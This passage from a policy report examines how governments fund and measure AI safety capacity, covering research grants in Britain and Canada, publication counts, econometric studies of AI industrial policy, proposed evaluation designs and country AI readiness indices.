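Some of the grants went to people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to study how to control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Without the grants, this work was probably less likely to happen than work by an established safety group, which might have found another funder. The Challenge Fund requires research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according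 to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Applicants have an obvious reason to promise this, and the promise is hard to check.

In February 2026 the British government also promised a second round of the Alignment Project, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Later that year, the AI Security Institute wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A university can finish a project with a single grant, but it will hesitate to hire a permanent professor with only one.

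### Canada's safety grants

Canada's safety institute gave CIFAR more than half of its first C$50 million to run an independent research programme, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. Early in 2026 it added four projects on alignment and eight on the social side of AI safety, with each group sharing about C$1 million. CIFAR had then awarded roughly C$4.4 million, or 16 percent of its C$27 million, about a quarter of the way through the institute's first five years. This is a slow start, but not unusual for a new grant programme.

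The four alignment projects are Canada's part of the British-led programme. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In one project that could directly improve model evaluation, Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is developing ways to estimate the risk of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

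Most of the eight social projects would count as safety research only under a broad definition. Three study misinformation or political persuasion, and another is developing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The projects address real risks, but they will not show whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid.

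### Industrial reliability and trusted AI

France's Confiance.ai is the clearest example of safety research for industry. Thirteen companies and research bodies, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, founded it. It developed methods for making AI dependable in products such as aircraft and cars. For example, a manufacturer needs evidence that a vision system will recognise an obstacle in fog.

This kind of research adds to safety capacity because regulators will have to inspect AI in cars and machines. It is less useful for examining a chatbot that can write malicious code, since the chatbot has no fixed task and its users may try to misuse it. A country could therefore be good at certifying industrial AI and still have few people who can test advanced models.

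The American, European, Singaporean and Japanese programmes also mostly began with trust and reliability. The National Science Foundation's programme focused most narrowly on safety and relied partly on Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Singapore's centre later became the national safety institute, so money meant for digital trust research helped build a body that tests AI.

### Two percent or six percent

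The longest-running count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications. The project trained a machine-learning model to find safety articles in a large database, using a very broad definition of safety. The count's first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, on topics from data poisoning to gender bias. The project's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000. In both periods, safety made up about 2 percent of AI research.

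The Emerging Technology Observatory's newer country figures imply about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on medical AI at nearly 200,000, or roughly a tenth of all AI research. The total would then be about 2 million articles, and safety would make up a little under 3 percent of them. This rough calculation suggests that safety's share has not changed much.

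Counts at leading conferences give much higher figures. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. The share of such papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook the share on AI ethics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covered three machine-learning conferences, found 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in the part of 2026 it covered. The close agreement for 2025 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because both counts used similar categories and language models from the same company, DeepSeek.

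| Count | Research covered | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory, 2018–2023 | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | Safety, very broadly defined | About 2% |
| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | Ten conferences | Safety, narrowly defined | 6.4% |
| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | Ten conferences | Safety and ethics together | 12.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2025 | Three conferences | Safety, narrowly defined | 6.1% |
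| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Four general AI conferences | Papers matching "responsible AI" keywords | About 8% |

The broadest definition of safety in the table gives the smallest share because the observatory compares safety research with all AI research, including a huge number of articles that apply AI to medicine and other fields. Few of those articles would appear at a leading machine-learning conference. Either 2 percent or 6 percent can be correct, depending on which research a government wants to compare safety research with.

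The definition also affects the count when the papers are the same. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to separate safety from ethics, and counted general robustness research as safety. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications, only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety met the narrower definition. Another 31 percent were about reliability or explaining a model's decisions, and 32 percent were ordinary machine learning.

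The counts also differ on the trend under a broad definition. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI had stayed at around 8 percent of papers at general conferences since 2019. In Silva and Oduro's data, the combined share of safety and ethics rose from 5 to 12 percent between 2020 and 2025. The two counts cover different conferences, and a fixed list of keywords may miss papers that use newer terms. The rise in narrowly defined safety research is better established than any rise in the broader field.

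### Growth before the grants

Safety's share at the ten conferences rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 percent. Neither the Alignment Project nor CIFAR's safety programme had awarded grants by then, so they cannot explain the rise. The American programme made its first awards in late 2023 and could have contributed only a little. ChatGPT is a more likely cause, since it gave researchers a powerful system to study and a reason to worry about it.

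Only a minority of the newer safety papers involve specialist safety organisations or funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the papers' author lists and acknowledgements for known ones. In 2026, it found them in 150 of the 954 safety papers it could read. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 papers over the whole period, far more than any other charitable funder. The true numbers are somewhat higher, because the search missed some organisations.

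The remaining authors still need salaries and computers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that, across AI research as a whole, public or non-profit organisations funded 51 percent of papers at leading conferences from 2018 to 2022, and big technology companies funded 10 percent. If safety research is similar, much of its public support comes from ordinary university funding, including money from national AI strategies, and governments may have paid for a good deal of safety research without planning to.

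### What the country totals can show

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page credits an article to every country where one of its authors works. Its figures for 2019 to 2024 are:

| Country | Articles | Growth | Among the most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
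| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 |

India published nearly as many articles as Britain but only a third as many highly cited ones. Its growth rate is also less remarkable than it seems because the country started from a low base.

Data on changes over time are less reliable. American authors contributed to 40 percent of safety articles in the observatory's first edition, 30 percent in the second and 21 percent in the latest data. Other countries' output did grow faster, but the observatory also improved its records of where authors work, so the three figures are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI reports an even more abrupt change, with American researchers' responsible AI papers at six conferences falling from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. American researchers' interest is unlikely to have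 halved in one year, so a change in the data may explain part of the fall.

A country's total number of safety papers also depends on how much AI research it does. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, reporting on the observatory's data, put safety at about 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021, compared with 2 percent worldwide. This share is a better sign of priorities than the raw total, but it does not show whether researchers were following a government strategy, a company's interests or their own.

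### Canada's research chairs

Canada is the best case for separating a strategy's aims from its side effects. To recruit and retain leading researchers, its 2017 strategy created research chairs, which help universities pay for AI professors and their laboratories. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that CIFAR had allocated the programme's full C$162.2 million to 143 chair holders by May 2026. The strategy did not require any of them to work on safety.

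Some chair holders have worked on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, who holds a chair, led the international scientific report that CIFAR used to set the first priorities of its safety programme. He also leads one of the programme's first ten projects, which studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKPGToday's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). LawZero, a non-profit he founded, has a grant from the Alignment Project. David Duvenaud, another chair holder, works on AI safety at the University of Toronto.

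Chair holders also lead three of the four Canadian alignment projects and take part in two of the eight social projects. Catherine Régis, who helps direct the programme, holds a chair too, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

CIFAR's Elissa Strome, who runs the national strategy, partly credits it for this network of researchers. She has an interest in saying so, but the claim is reasonable. How much credit the strategy deserves depends on what the researchers would have done without it. Bengio had already worked in Montreal for more than two decades before 2017, though the strategy may have helped keep him there and attract younger colleagues. When a professor moves from New York to Alberta for a chair, Canada gains expertise without any increase in the world's total.

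The publication figures show no unusual effect in Canada. It produced about 37 safety articles per million people between 2019 and 2024, close to the rates in Britain and the United States and below Australia's 45. Its output grew at almost the same rate as Germany's. However, these articles cover safety in the broadest sense, and a few influential researchers could matter a great deal without changing the national total.

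The chairs were also open to people with very different goals. CIFAR renewed Jeff Clune's chair at the same time as Duvenaud's, and Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to develop AI that improves itself. Because professors choose their own subjects, the programme can fund research that makes advanced AI harder to control as well as research on controlling it.

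Supporters of open-ended research can reply that this freedom made the chairs useful. In 2017, no minister could have written a sensible grant call on jailbreaking chatbots, because those chatbots did not yet exist. Professors could change direction as soon as the risks became clearer, while a government programme would have needed a new budget. But a government cannot count on the result, because chair holders are free to leave safety research and have no duty to test models for the state.

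An average chair has cost about C$1.1 million. If 20 of the 143 holders worked mainly on safety, their chairs would have cost almost as much as CIFAR's entire safety programme. The figure of 20 is an assumption, used to illustrate how large an unplanned contribution could be. Reserving some of the new chairs planned in the 2026 strategy for safety would make the contribution more dependable, but it would tempt applicants to relabel their existing work as safety research.

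### Research that paper counts miss

Companies do a large part of AI safety research, and they choose what to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared research from leading AI companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies published 255 papers on safety and reliability, a fifth of their work on generative AI. The universities published 438, or 14 percent of theirs. The companies published little research on what happens after a product's release, although they are the ones with the data. They may study this privately, which would help their own products but leave outsiders with nothing to check.

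Model evaluation is even harder to see in the conference counts. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on testing for dangerous abilities and one on biological risk among 2,182 safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 55 on dangerous abilities and three on biological risk among 2,328. The British and American institutes publish their test results in government reports or keep them confidential. A country that moved ten researchers from a university to a testing institute might publish fewer papers while gaining safety capacity.

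The papers that do appear often cover subjects researchers can study without special access. Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, makes up about a third of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Nearly 94 percent of the safety papers use automated measurements, and only about 1 percent study people, as uplift studies must. Funding a few uplift studies could fill a more serious gap than a hundred more automated tests would, though it would barely change the paper count.

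Citations are only a partial measure of what safety research achieves. They show which papers other researchers noticed, and safety articles receive more of them than AI articles in general. But a widely cited method may never make a commercial model safer, and a confidential report may receive no citations even if it leads a company to fix a fault.

Grants can also train people, who are more useful to a government than papers. Each of the first ten Canadian projects had C$100,000 to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). That could be up to 20 people, which is many compared with the small technical team that Canada's safety institute can afford. CIFAR could track where they go next. If most of them join AI companies, the grants may still improve safety there, but the government will have to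 keep looking for its own testers.

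## Statistical studies of whether AI industrial policy causes results

Canada's output of AI safety articles grew quickly after the country adopted its AI strategy, but so did Germany's. Growth after a strategy reflects both the strategy's effect and everything else that happened in those years, including cheaper computing and the release of ChatGPT. Comparing Canada with Germany doesn't isolate the strategy's effect either, because Germany published its own strategy in 2018.

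Several economists have used statistical methods to separate the effects of AI policies from background trends. They have measured patents, software and investment, but not safety.

### Why more support can go with worse results

Comparing countries or industries by how much support they received can mislead, because governments don't hand out support at random. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, demonstrate this with a simple model of an industry's performance, g:

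g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

A is how well the industry would do if markets worked perfectly. The market failure θ, between 0 and 1, might come from research whose benefits go mostly to other firms. The subsidy s offsets part of this failure, and the last term is the subsidy's cost. This cost rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows, so even a government that cares only about the public good would offset only part of the failure.

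For example, suppose A is 10 and the subsidy costs 5s². The best subsidy is then equal to θ, which gives these results for two industries:

| | Small market failure (θ = 0.2) | Large market failure (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best subsidy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Performance without it | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Performance with it | 8.2 | 5.8 |

The subsidy helps both industries, but it helps the second much more. An analyst who sees only the subsidies and the final performance, however, will find that the industry with three times the subsidy is doing worse, and may conclude that subsidies do harm. A government that gave the money to its political friends could produce the same pattern. Juhász and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use such correlations to tell a good industrial policy from a corrupt one, although much of the early research relied on them.

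Safety data could be misleading in the same way. A country with many powerful AI companies has more reason to open an AI safety institute and is also likely to have more AI incidents. Countries with institutes could therefore have more incidents than countries without them, even if every institute prevented harm.

### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose one country opens an AI safety institute and a similar country doesn't. The numbers of safety specialists in the two countries, which are invented here, develop like this:

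| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with an institute | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Country without one | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 15 |

The second country gained 15 specialists, which is an estimate of how many the first would have gained without the institute. That would have given the first country 55 specialists, so the institute added 15 more.

This estimate is correct only if the two countries' totals would have moved in parallel without the institute, which nobody can observe. It also depends on whether "in parallel" means growing by the same amount or by the same percentage. The second country's total grew by 50 percent. If the first country's total had grown by the same percentage without the institute, it would have reached 60, and the effect would be 10. Both calculations use the same data, so a researcher has to justify the choice between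 them.

An event study makes the comparison year by year. Suppose the first country had 10 more specialists than the second in each of the three years before its institute opened, and the gap then widened to 14, 19 and 25. The steady gap beforehand makes it more plausible that the gap would have stayed near 10 without the institute. If the gap had instead grown from 4 to 7 to 10 before the opening, the first country would already have been pulling ahead, and the institute would account for less of the later increase.

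When no single country is a good match, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares the country with a weighted average of several others. For example, an equally weighted average of a country with 60 specialists and one with 20 would match the starting figure of 40. In practice, researchers choose weights that reproduce the country's record over many years before the institute opens, then track the average afterward. If the average reaches 58 while the real country reaches 70, the estimated effect is 12 specialists. Researchers then repeat the exercise for countries that never opened an institute. If several of those also differ from their averages by 12 or more, the result could easily be due to chance.

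### More novel patents, but fewer patents

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, comes closest to testing national AI strategies. It studies inventors in 42 countries and covers about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. To identify national AI policies, the researchers had a language model classify each description in the OECD's policy database ten times, and kept the policies it classified as both national and AI-related at least seven times.

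The study used difference-in-differences, comparing inventors before and after their country's first AI policy with inventors in countries that had no such policy yet. Because it tracked the same individuals over time, lasting differences in talent or national culture could not produce the result. It also avoided a known flaw in older versions of the method, which can use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones even though the early policies may still be taking effect.

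After a country adopted a policy, the share of an inventor's patents that were novel rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11 percent of the average share. A patent counted as novel if no other patent filed that year closely resembled it. The total number of patents kept rising in countries with policies, but more slowly than elsewhere, so it fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison group. Average citations per patent fell by about 30 percent.

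Liu and colleagues argue that the policies pushed inventors towards riskier work, which lowers output before it brings benefits. Novel patents were more likely than others to receive no citations, and more likely to be among the most cited. Eight years after a policy, patents in the top 1 percent for citations had become more common than in the comparison group, though the total number of patents was still lower.

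Several checks support the link between AI policy and the fall in patents. Patents outside AI fell much less, and those declines were not statistically significant. When the researchers assigned policy dates to countries at random, only about 3 percent of the simulations produced a comparable fall. They also found no drop in military AI patents, although they would have expected one if governments were keeping more inventions secret.

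However, the eight-year recovery is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the filings end in 2019 and only countries whose first policy dates from 2011 can have eight years of follow-up. One is the United States, whose first policy in the study, the National Robotics Initiative, was a research programme that began years before any national AI strategy. A country whose first policy came in 2017 has only two later years of data. The study therefore shows very little about the long-term effects of the strategies that followed Canada's.

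There are other reasons for caution. The paper gives two totals for the number of policies, 120 and 188, without reconciling them. It argues that governments were not reacting to a slump, but its country-level results show they were more likely to adopt a policy where the number of AI inventors was already falling. The measure of novelty could also mislead, because a company that filed one application instead of five near-identical ones would appear less productive and more original even if its research had not changed.

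American patents that acknowledge government funding only partly support the argument. They were more likely than other patents to be novel, but less likely either to fail completely or to reach the top 1 percent. This looks more like funders carefully choosing decent projects than seeking out risky ones.

One finding relevant to safety is that policies relying on guidance and regulation, including ethical standards, reduced both novelty and the number of patents. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) similarly found that, among AI standards, technical ones such as those for exchanging data encouraged companies to invest, while frameworks on privacy and AI's effects on society discouraged it.

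Opponents of regulation could fairly cite both studies as evidence that protective rules have a downside. But neither study measures what the rules protect. A privacy rule that stops a company from building an intrusive product may reduce patents and investment because it works. Liu and colleagues only suspect that rules restricted inventors' freedom, and they call for more research. Their data end before the EU's AI Act and the first AI safety institutes.

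### Police video and commercial software

A narrower study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), gives more convincing evidence of cause and effect. It examined whether Chinese facial-recognition companies developed more commercial software after gaining access to police data. A company that analyses street video for the police can train its algorithms on that video, then adapt them for customers such as shops.

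The researchers identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They counted each company's new software in official registration records and used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer. A police contract counted as data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median area.

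The researchers compared companies whose first police contract was data-rich with companies whose first was data-poor. Both groups gained money, reputation and political connections from working for the police, but the data-rich group probably had access to much more video. Comparing companies that won police contracts with those that didn't would have mixed the value of the data with the value of those other benefits.

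Three years after a data-poor contract, companies had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the study's model would predict without the contract. Companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more than that, an increase of 20 percent over the number released before the contract. The 95 percent confidence interval for these additional 1.9 products is roughly 0.8 to 2.9, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, which suggests that police work did not crowd out their commercial work.

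The companies with data-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded, and might have grown faster anyway. But an event study found no significant difference between the two groups' software output before the contracts. Controlling for age, funding and earlier output also barely changed the result. Sorting products by customer was less reliable, with a median accuracy of 72 percent, but stricter thresholds for calling a product commercial did not change the findings.

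This is good evidence that government data can help AI companies develop products. It does not show whether China's 2017 plan worked as a whole, and other industries may depend less on data that only the state has. It also does not show that the software was safe or desirable, because a facial-recognition system that wrongly identified shoppers as thieves would count as a new product just as a reliable one would.

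### Government money that arrives first

China's national and local governments also invest in AI companies through venture capital funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced these investments through up to four layers of funds that invest in other funds. From 2000 to 2023, government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies.

Government funds put more of their money into poorer regions than private funds did, and chose companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had produced about three times as much software as those backed by government funds. But the government-backed companies later increased their software output by around 500 percent, growing faster than the privately backed ones.

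That comparison favours companies with a low starting point. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to twelve adds more products but grows by 300 percent. Companies with private backing had produced more software in total by 2023. The study also identifies AI companies by keywords in their business registrations, including "big data" and "automation", so some may do little work on AI.

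Government and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the companies, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of them. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a direct choice as a sign that the company is promising or suits the government's plans.

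This is plausible, but the order of the investments does not prove that one caused the other. Government funds might invest at an earlier stage in companies that would have attracted private money anyway. The 71 percent also excludes the 5,508 companies that received government money but no private money. The researchers call their work descriptive and write that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the investment.

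### China's pilot zones

China's AI pilot zones appeal to researchers because some cities gained zone status while many others did not. The science ministry created the first seven zones in 2019 and planned to have about 20 by 2023, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

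Peng and Cai (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience*, used difference-in-differences on data from 283 cities between 2010 and 2023 and found that zone status raised a combined index of urban resilience, or a city's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, by 0.038. A city could improve its score while its hospitals used untested AI systems, so the index does not measure AI safety, although resilience sounds closer to safety than any other outcome in these studies.

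The ministry did not choose the zones at random. Beijing and Shanghai were among the first, and few Chinese cities are good comparisons for either. The first zones also opened just before the Covid-19 pandemic, so if large, technologically advanced cities coped with it differently from others, the estimated effect of the zones could include that difference. Peng and Cai present their result as the effect of AI itself, but even a perfect comparison would show only the effect of zone status.

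Other researchers have used the same zones to study rural incomes, carbon emissions and companies' sustainability. AI policy could have improved all of these, but when one designation seems to improve almost everything, the cities that received it may already have been doing well.

### What the studies measure

| Study | Design | Outcome | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Difference-in-differences, 42 countries | Patents and citations | Novel share up 2.8 points; patents down about 9% relative to comparison group | Short follow-up for recent strategies |
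| Canayaz and Wang | International study of AI standards | Investment and patents | Technical standards encourage investment; societal and privacy frameworks discourage it | No measure of harm avoided |
| Beraja and colleagues, police contracts | Triple differences and event study | Software products | 1.9 more commercial products in three years | One industry in one country |
| Beraja and colleagues, venture capital | Descriptive comparison | Investment and software | Government invested first in 71% of jointly funded companies | Does not establish cause |
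| Peng and Cai | Difference-in-differences, 283 cities | Urban resilience index | Up 0.038 | Zone cities differ from others; pandemic |

These studies provide evidence about competitiveness. None of them measures whether AI systems became safer or whether governments gained people who could test them. Economists can draw on large databases of patents, products and investment, but there is no international register of model testers or of faults that developers have fixed.

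Juhász and colleagues distinguish between an effective policy, which changes what it was meant to change, and a successful one, which corrects a real market failure without causing too much damage elsewhere. A subsidy might greatly increase investment in steel when the real problem is in pharmaceuticals. Similarly, an AI strategy could double the number of start-ups when the country most lacks people who can find dangerous faults in the start-ups' products.

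### What a test of safety capacity would need

To estimate whether AI safety institutes add specialists, researchers would need annual counts of the people in each country who can test AI models, all made with the same method. The counts should start several years before the institutes opened and include people in universities and companies, so that researchers don't mistake a specialist who moves to an institute for a new one.

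The comparison group is harder to find. Most institutes opened within a period of about fifteen months, just after ChatGPT increased interest in AI safety almost everywhere. Few countries with large AI industries lack one. EU members without their own institute are an imperfect comparison because the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all of them.

There are also too few countries for a precise answer. Suppose ten countries with institutes gained an average of 15 more specialists than ten without, and the standard deviation of the change within each group was about 20. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −4 to 34, so the institutes might have had no effect or a very large one. Narrowing the interval to between 6 and 24 would require 40 countries in each group, but fewer than 40 countries have institutes.

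People also move between countries. In the earlier example, suppose five of the specialists at the new institute came from the country without one. If they had stayed, that country would have gained 20 specialists instead of 15, and the country with the institute would have reached 60 without it. The institute therefore added 10 specialists in its own country and only 5 across both, but difference-in-differences still gives 15.

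Effects can also spread within companies. Japan's Technopolis programme in the 1980s gave firms tax breaks for high-tech manufacturing outside the main cities. Juhász and colleagues report that, among firms with several plants, employment grew by more than six times as much at plants outside the programme's areas as at plants inside them. Fixes to AI models also spread across borders, so comparing countries can miss their benefit.

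Researchers or AI models would be easier to study than whole countries. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. A study could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, counting how many in each group still worked on safety after three years and how many had joined a public testing body. The two groups would be small, but much more alike than Britain and a country with no institute.

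Researchers could also compare AI models on either side of a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and it places extra duties on the providers of such models. Models just above and just below the threshold may be otherwise similar, so a difference in how well their safeguards work could show the effect of those duties. But some companies may deliberately stay below the threshold, which could make the comparison less reliable.

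An institute with time to test only 20 of 40 similar models in depth could run an experiment by choosing the 20 by lottery. A separate team that did not know which models were chosen could later measure how long it took to defeat each model's safeguards. A lottery would be irresponsible for models that already looked dangerous, and a developer might apply one fix to all its products, which would hide some of the benefit of testing. But if the institute would otherwise choose almost arbitrarily, a lottery would have little downside and could show whether testing makes safeguards harder to defeat.

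### Following a fault from report to repair

Some evaluators prefer process tracing, in which an investigator looks for evidence of each link in a supposed chain of cause and effect. This method suits an institution that is two or three years old and has few equivalents abroad. Unlike a comparison of two averages, it can also explain how a result came about.

The security flaws that the American centre reported in ChatGPT Agent would be a good case to study because no comparison country is necessary. An investigator could ask OpenAI for its internal records on the flaws. If its engineers had listed the same flaws a week before the centre's report, OpenAI did not learn of them from the centre. If the flaws first appear in the records on the day the report arrived, and the engineers cited the report when they changed the code, the centre almost certainly caused the repair.

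One well-documented success is weak evidence of how well the rest of an institute's work went, especially if the company chose to publish it. An investigator would need to examine every serious report, or a random sample, and would probably need the companies' cooperation. Even then, process tracing could not easily show whether the testers would have found as many faults if they had worked for the companies instead.

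Case studies can also miss a disappointing result. AI patents kept rising in the countries that Liu and colleagues studied, so an evaluator looking at only one of them could easily have called its policy a success. The shortfall appeared only in comparison with inventors elsewhere.

Statistical studies do not settle every argument about industrial policy. They are most convincing when support is assigned almost at random, but governments usually choose whom to support. Juhász and colleagues point out that sceptics can therefore dismiss a good result by arguing that officials would normally give in to lobbyists, and supporters can dismiss a bad one by arguing that officials would normally choose more carefully. Juhász and colleagues also consider many natural experiments too abstract to guide policy, and want more research on how governments carry out their programmes.

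For now, process tracing suits AI safety institutes better than statistical methods do, because there are few institutes but many individual faults to follow. Statistical methods are already practical for studying research grants and careers, which offer dozens or hundreds of cases. Both approaches depend on records that are hard to reconstruct later, such as the date of each fault report, the developer's response and the names of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Governments could start keeping these records now, very cheaply, even if nobody plans to analyse them for several years.

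## Country rankings and readiness indices: what they measure

Governments without such records often point to country rankings. The French government made world rankings one of the indicators for its AI strategy, and the Cour des comptes cited France's rise in the Global AI Index as an early sign of progress.

A ranking condenses dozens of figures into one score for each country. The publisher's choice of figures and weights determines what the score measures, and most publishers include very little related to safety capacity.

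### Inside the main indices

The British news company Tortoise launched the Global AI Index in 2019, and it now appears under the name of the newspaper The Observer. The 2025 edition ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources, according to Taiwan News. The indicators fall into seven categories: talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commercial ecosystem and government strategy. The publisher gives them different weights, which users cannot change. According to Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, many of the indicators are not about AI.

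None of the seven categories is for safety. Each of the 108 indicators counts for about 0.9 percent of the score on average, so even if one recorded whether a country had an AI safety institute, opening an institute would probably barely change the total. In the 2024 edition, which EUROSAI reprints in its audit, Saudi Arabia came first for government strategy and Britain, which has the largest known government team for testing AI models, came seventh.

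WITSA, a technology industry group, has since launched a separate Global AI Index with 83 indicators (WITSA, 2026), so a government that cites its rank in "the Global AI Index" could mean either one.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy ranking measures how active a country is in AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, using default weights from a panel of experts. Six of the indicators come under "responsible AI", and all six count submissions to academic conferences. Three others cover policy: whether a country has an AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed and how often its legislators mention AI. Another three cover social media, and lively online discussion of AI helped India reach fourth place, according to ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking*. The latest release, *The Global AI Vibrancy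 Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), has data up to 2024 and a streamlined set of indicators.

Until 2024, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index used equal weights at every level. It had three pillars, and the one for government had four parts. One of these, called Vision, had a single indicator, whether the country had a national AI strategy, which therefore made up a twelfth (8.3 percent) of the total score. Governance and ethics made up another 8.3 percent, but five indicators shared it, including privacy law, cybersecurity and ethical AI principles. Having a strategy therefore counted five times as much as having ethical principles, and employing people who could test an AI system did not count.

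Iida and colleagues rebuilt the index for 2025. It used to measure how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and now measures how far they can harness AI to benefit the public. It has 69 indicators in six pillars. One pillar, Resilience, covers how governments handle the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, and how they monitor and prepare for risks to national safety and security. If the six pillars have equal weight and safety makes up half of Resilience, safety counts for about 8 percent of the total score. This is a clear improvement on 2024, although monitoring risks can range from running a laboratory to setting up a committee.

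The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index gives a quarter of its weight to "regulation and ethics", but none of the indicators in that category is specific to AI. They measure how well the law adapts to digital businesses, how effective the government is, and how much say citizens have. Indicators elsewhere in the index include fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post.

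### Rankings of responsible AI

Two other indices cover governance but focus more on rights and policies than on testing. The Global Index on Responsible AI assessed 138 countries in 2024 on human rights, responsible AI governance and responsible AI capacities. Puerta Pereira warns that the index measures stated commitments and policies, and that its scores depend on self-reported data. The Netherlands and Germany scored highest, according to Aix-Marseille University. As of June 2026, neither was among the nine EU members that had named both kinds of authority the AI Act requires.

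The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, asks 12 questions about each country's AI policies and practices. A yes earns one point, a partial yes half a point and a no nothing. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) covers 80 countries and places Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK in the top group. Canada and the UK are both in that group even though the UK's safety institute has around ten times the annual budget of Canada's. The index is designed to assess democratic values, so it is a poor guide to which countries can examine a dangerous model.

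| Index | Indicators and weights | Closest match to safety capacity | Estimated weight | What the publisher counts there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index, 2025 | 108, unequal | No separate category | About 0.9% for an average indicator | No safety category to assess |
| Stanford, 2024 version | 42, set by experts | Responsible AI | 14% by number of indicators | Conference submissions |
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | 40, equal within each part | Governance and ethics | 8.3% | Laws, principles and general quality of government |
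| Oxford Insights, 2025 | 69 | Safety and security, within Resilience | About 8%, if pillars are equal and safety is half of one | Monitoring and preparation for risks |
| IMF, 2023 | 28, in four equal parts | None specific to AI | 0% | General quality of government |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2024 | 19, weighted by pillar | Nearly everything, on a broad count | Most of the score | Commitments and policies |
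| AI and Democratic Values Index, 2025 | 12, equal | Nearly everything, on a broad count | Most of the score | Policies and practices |

These weights use the broad count. On a narrow count, safety capacity has zero weight in Stanford's 2024 list, Oxford's 2024 list and the IMF's list, because none of them has an indicator for model testers, access to unreleased models or powers over AI developers.

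### France: thirteenth, fifth, sixth

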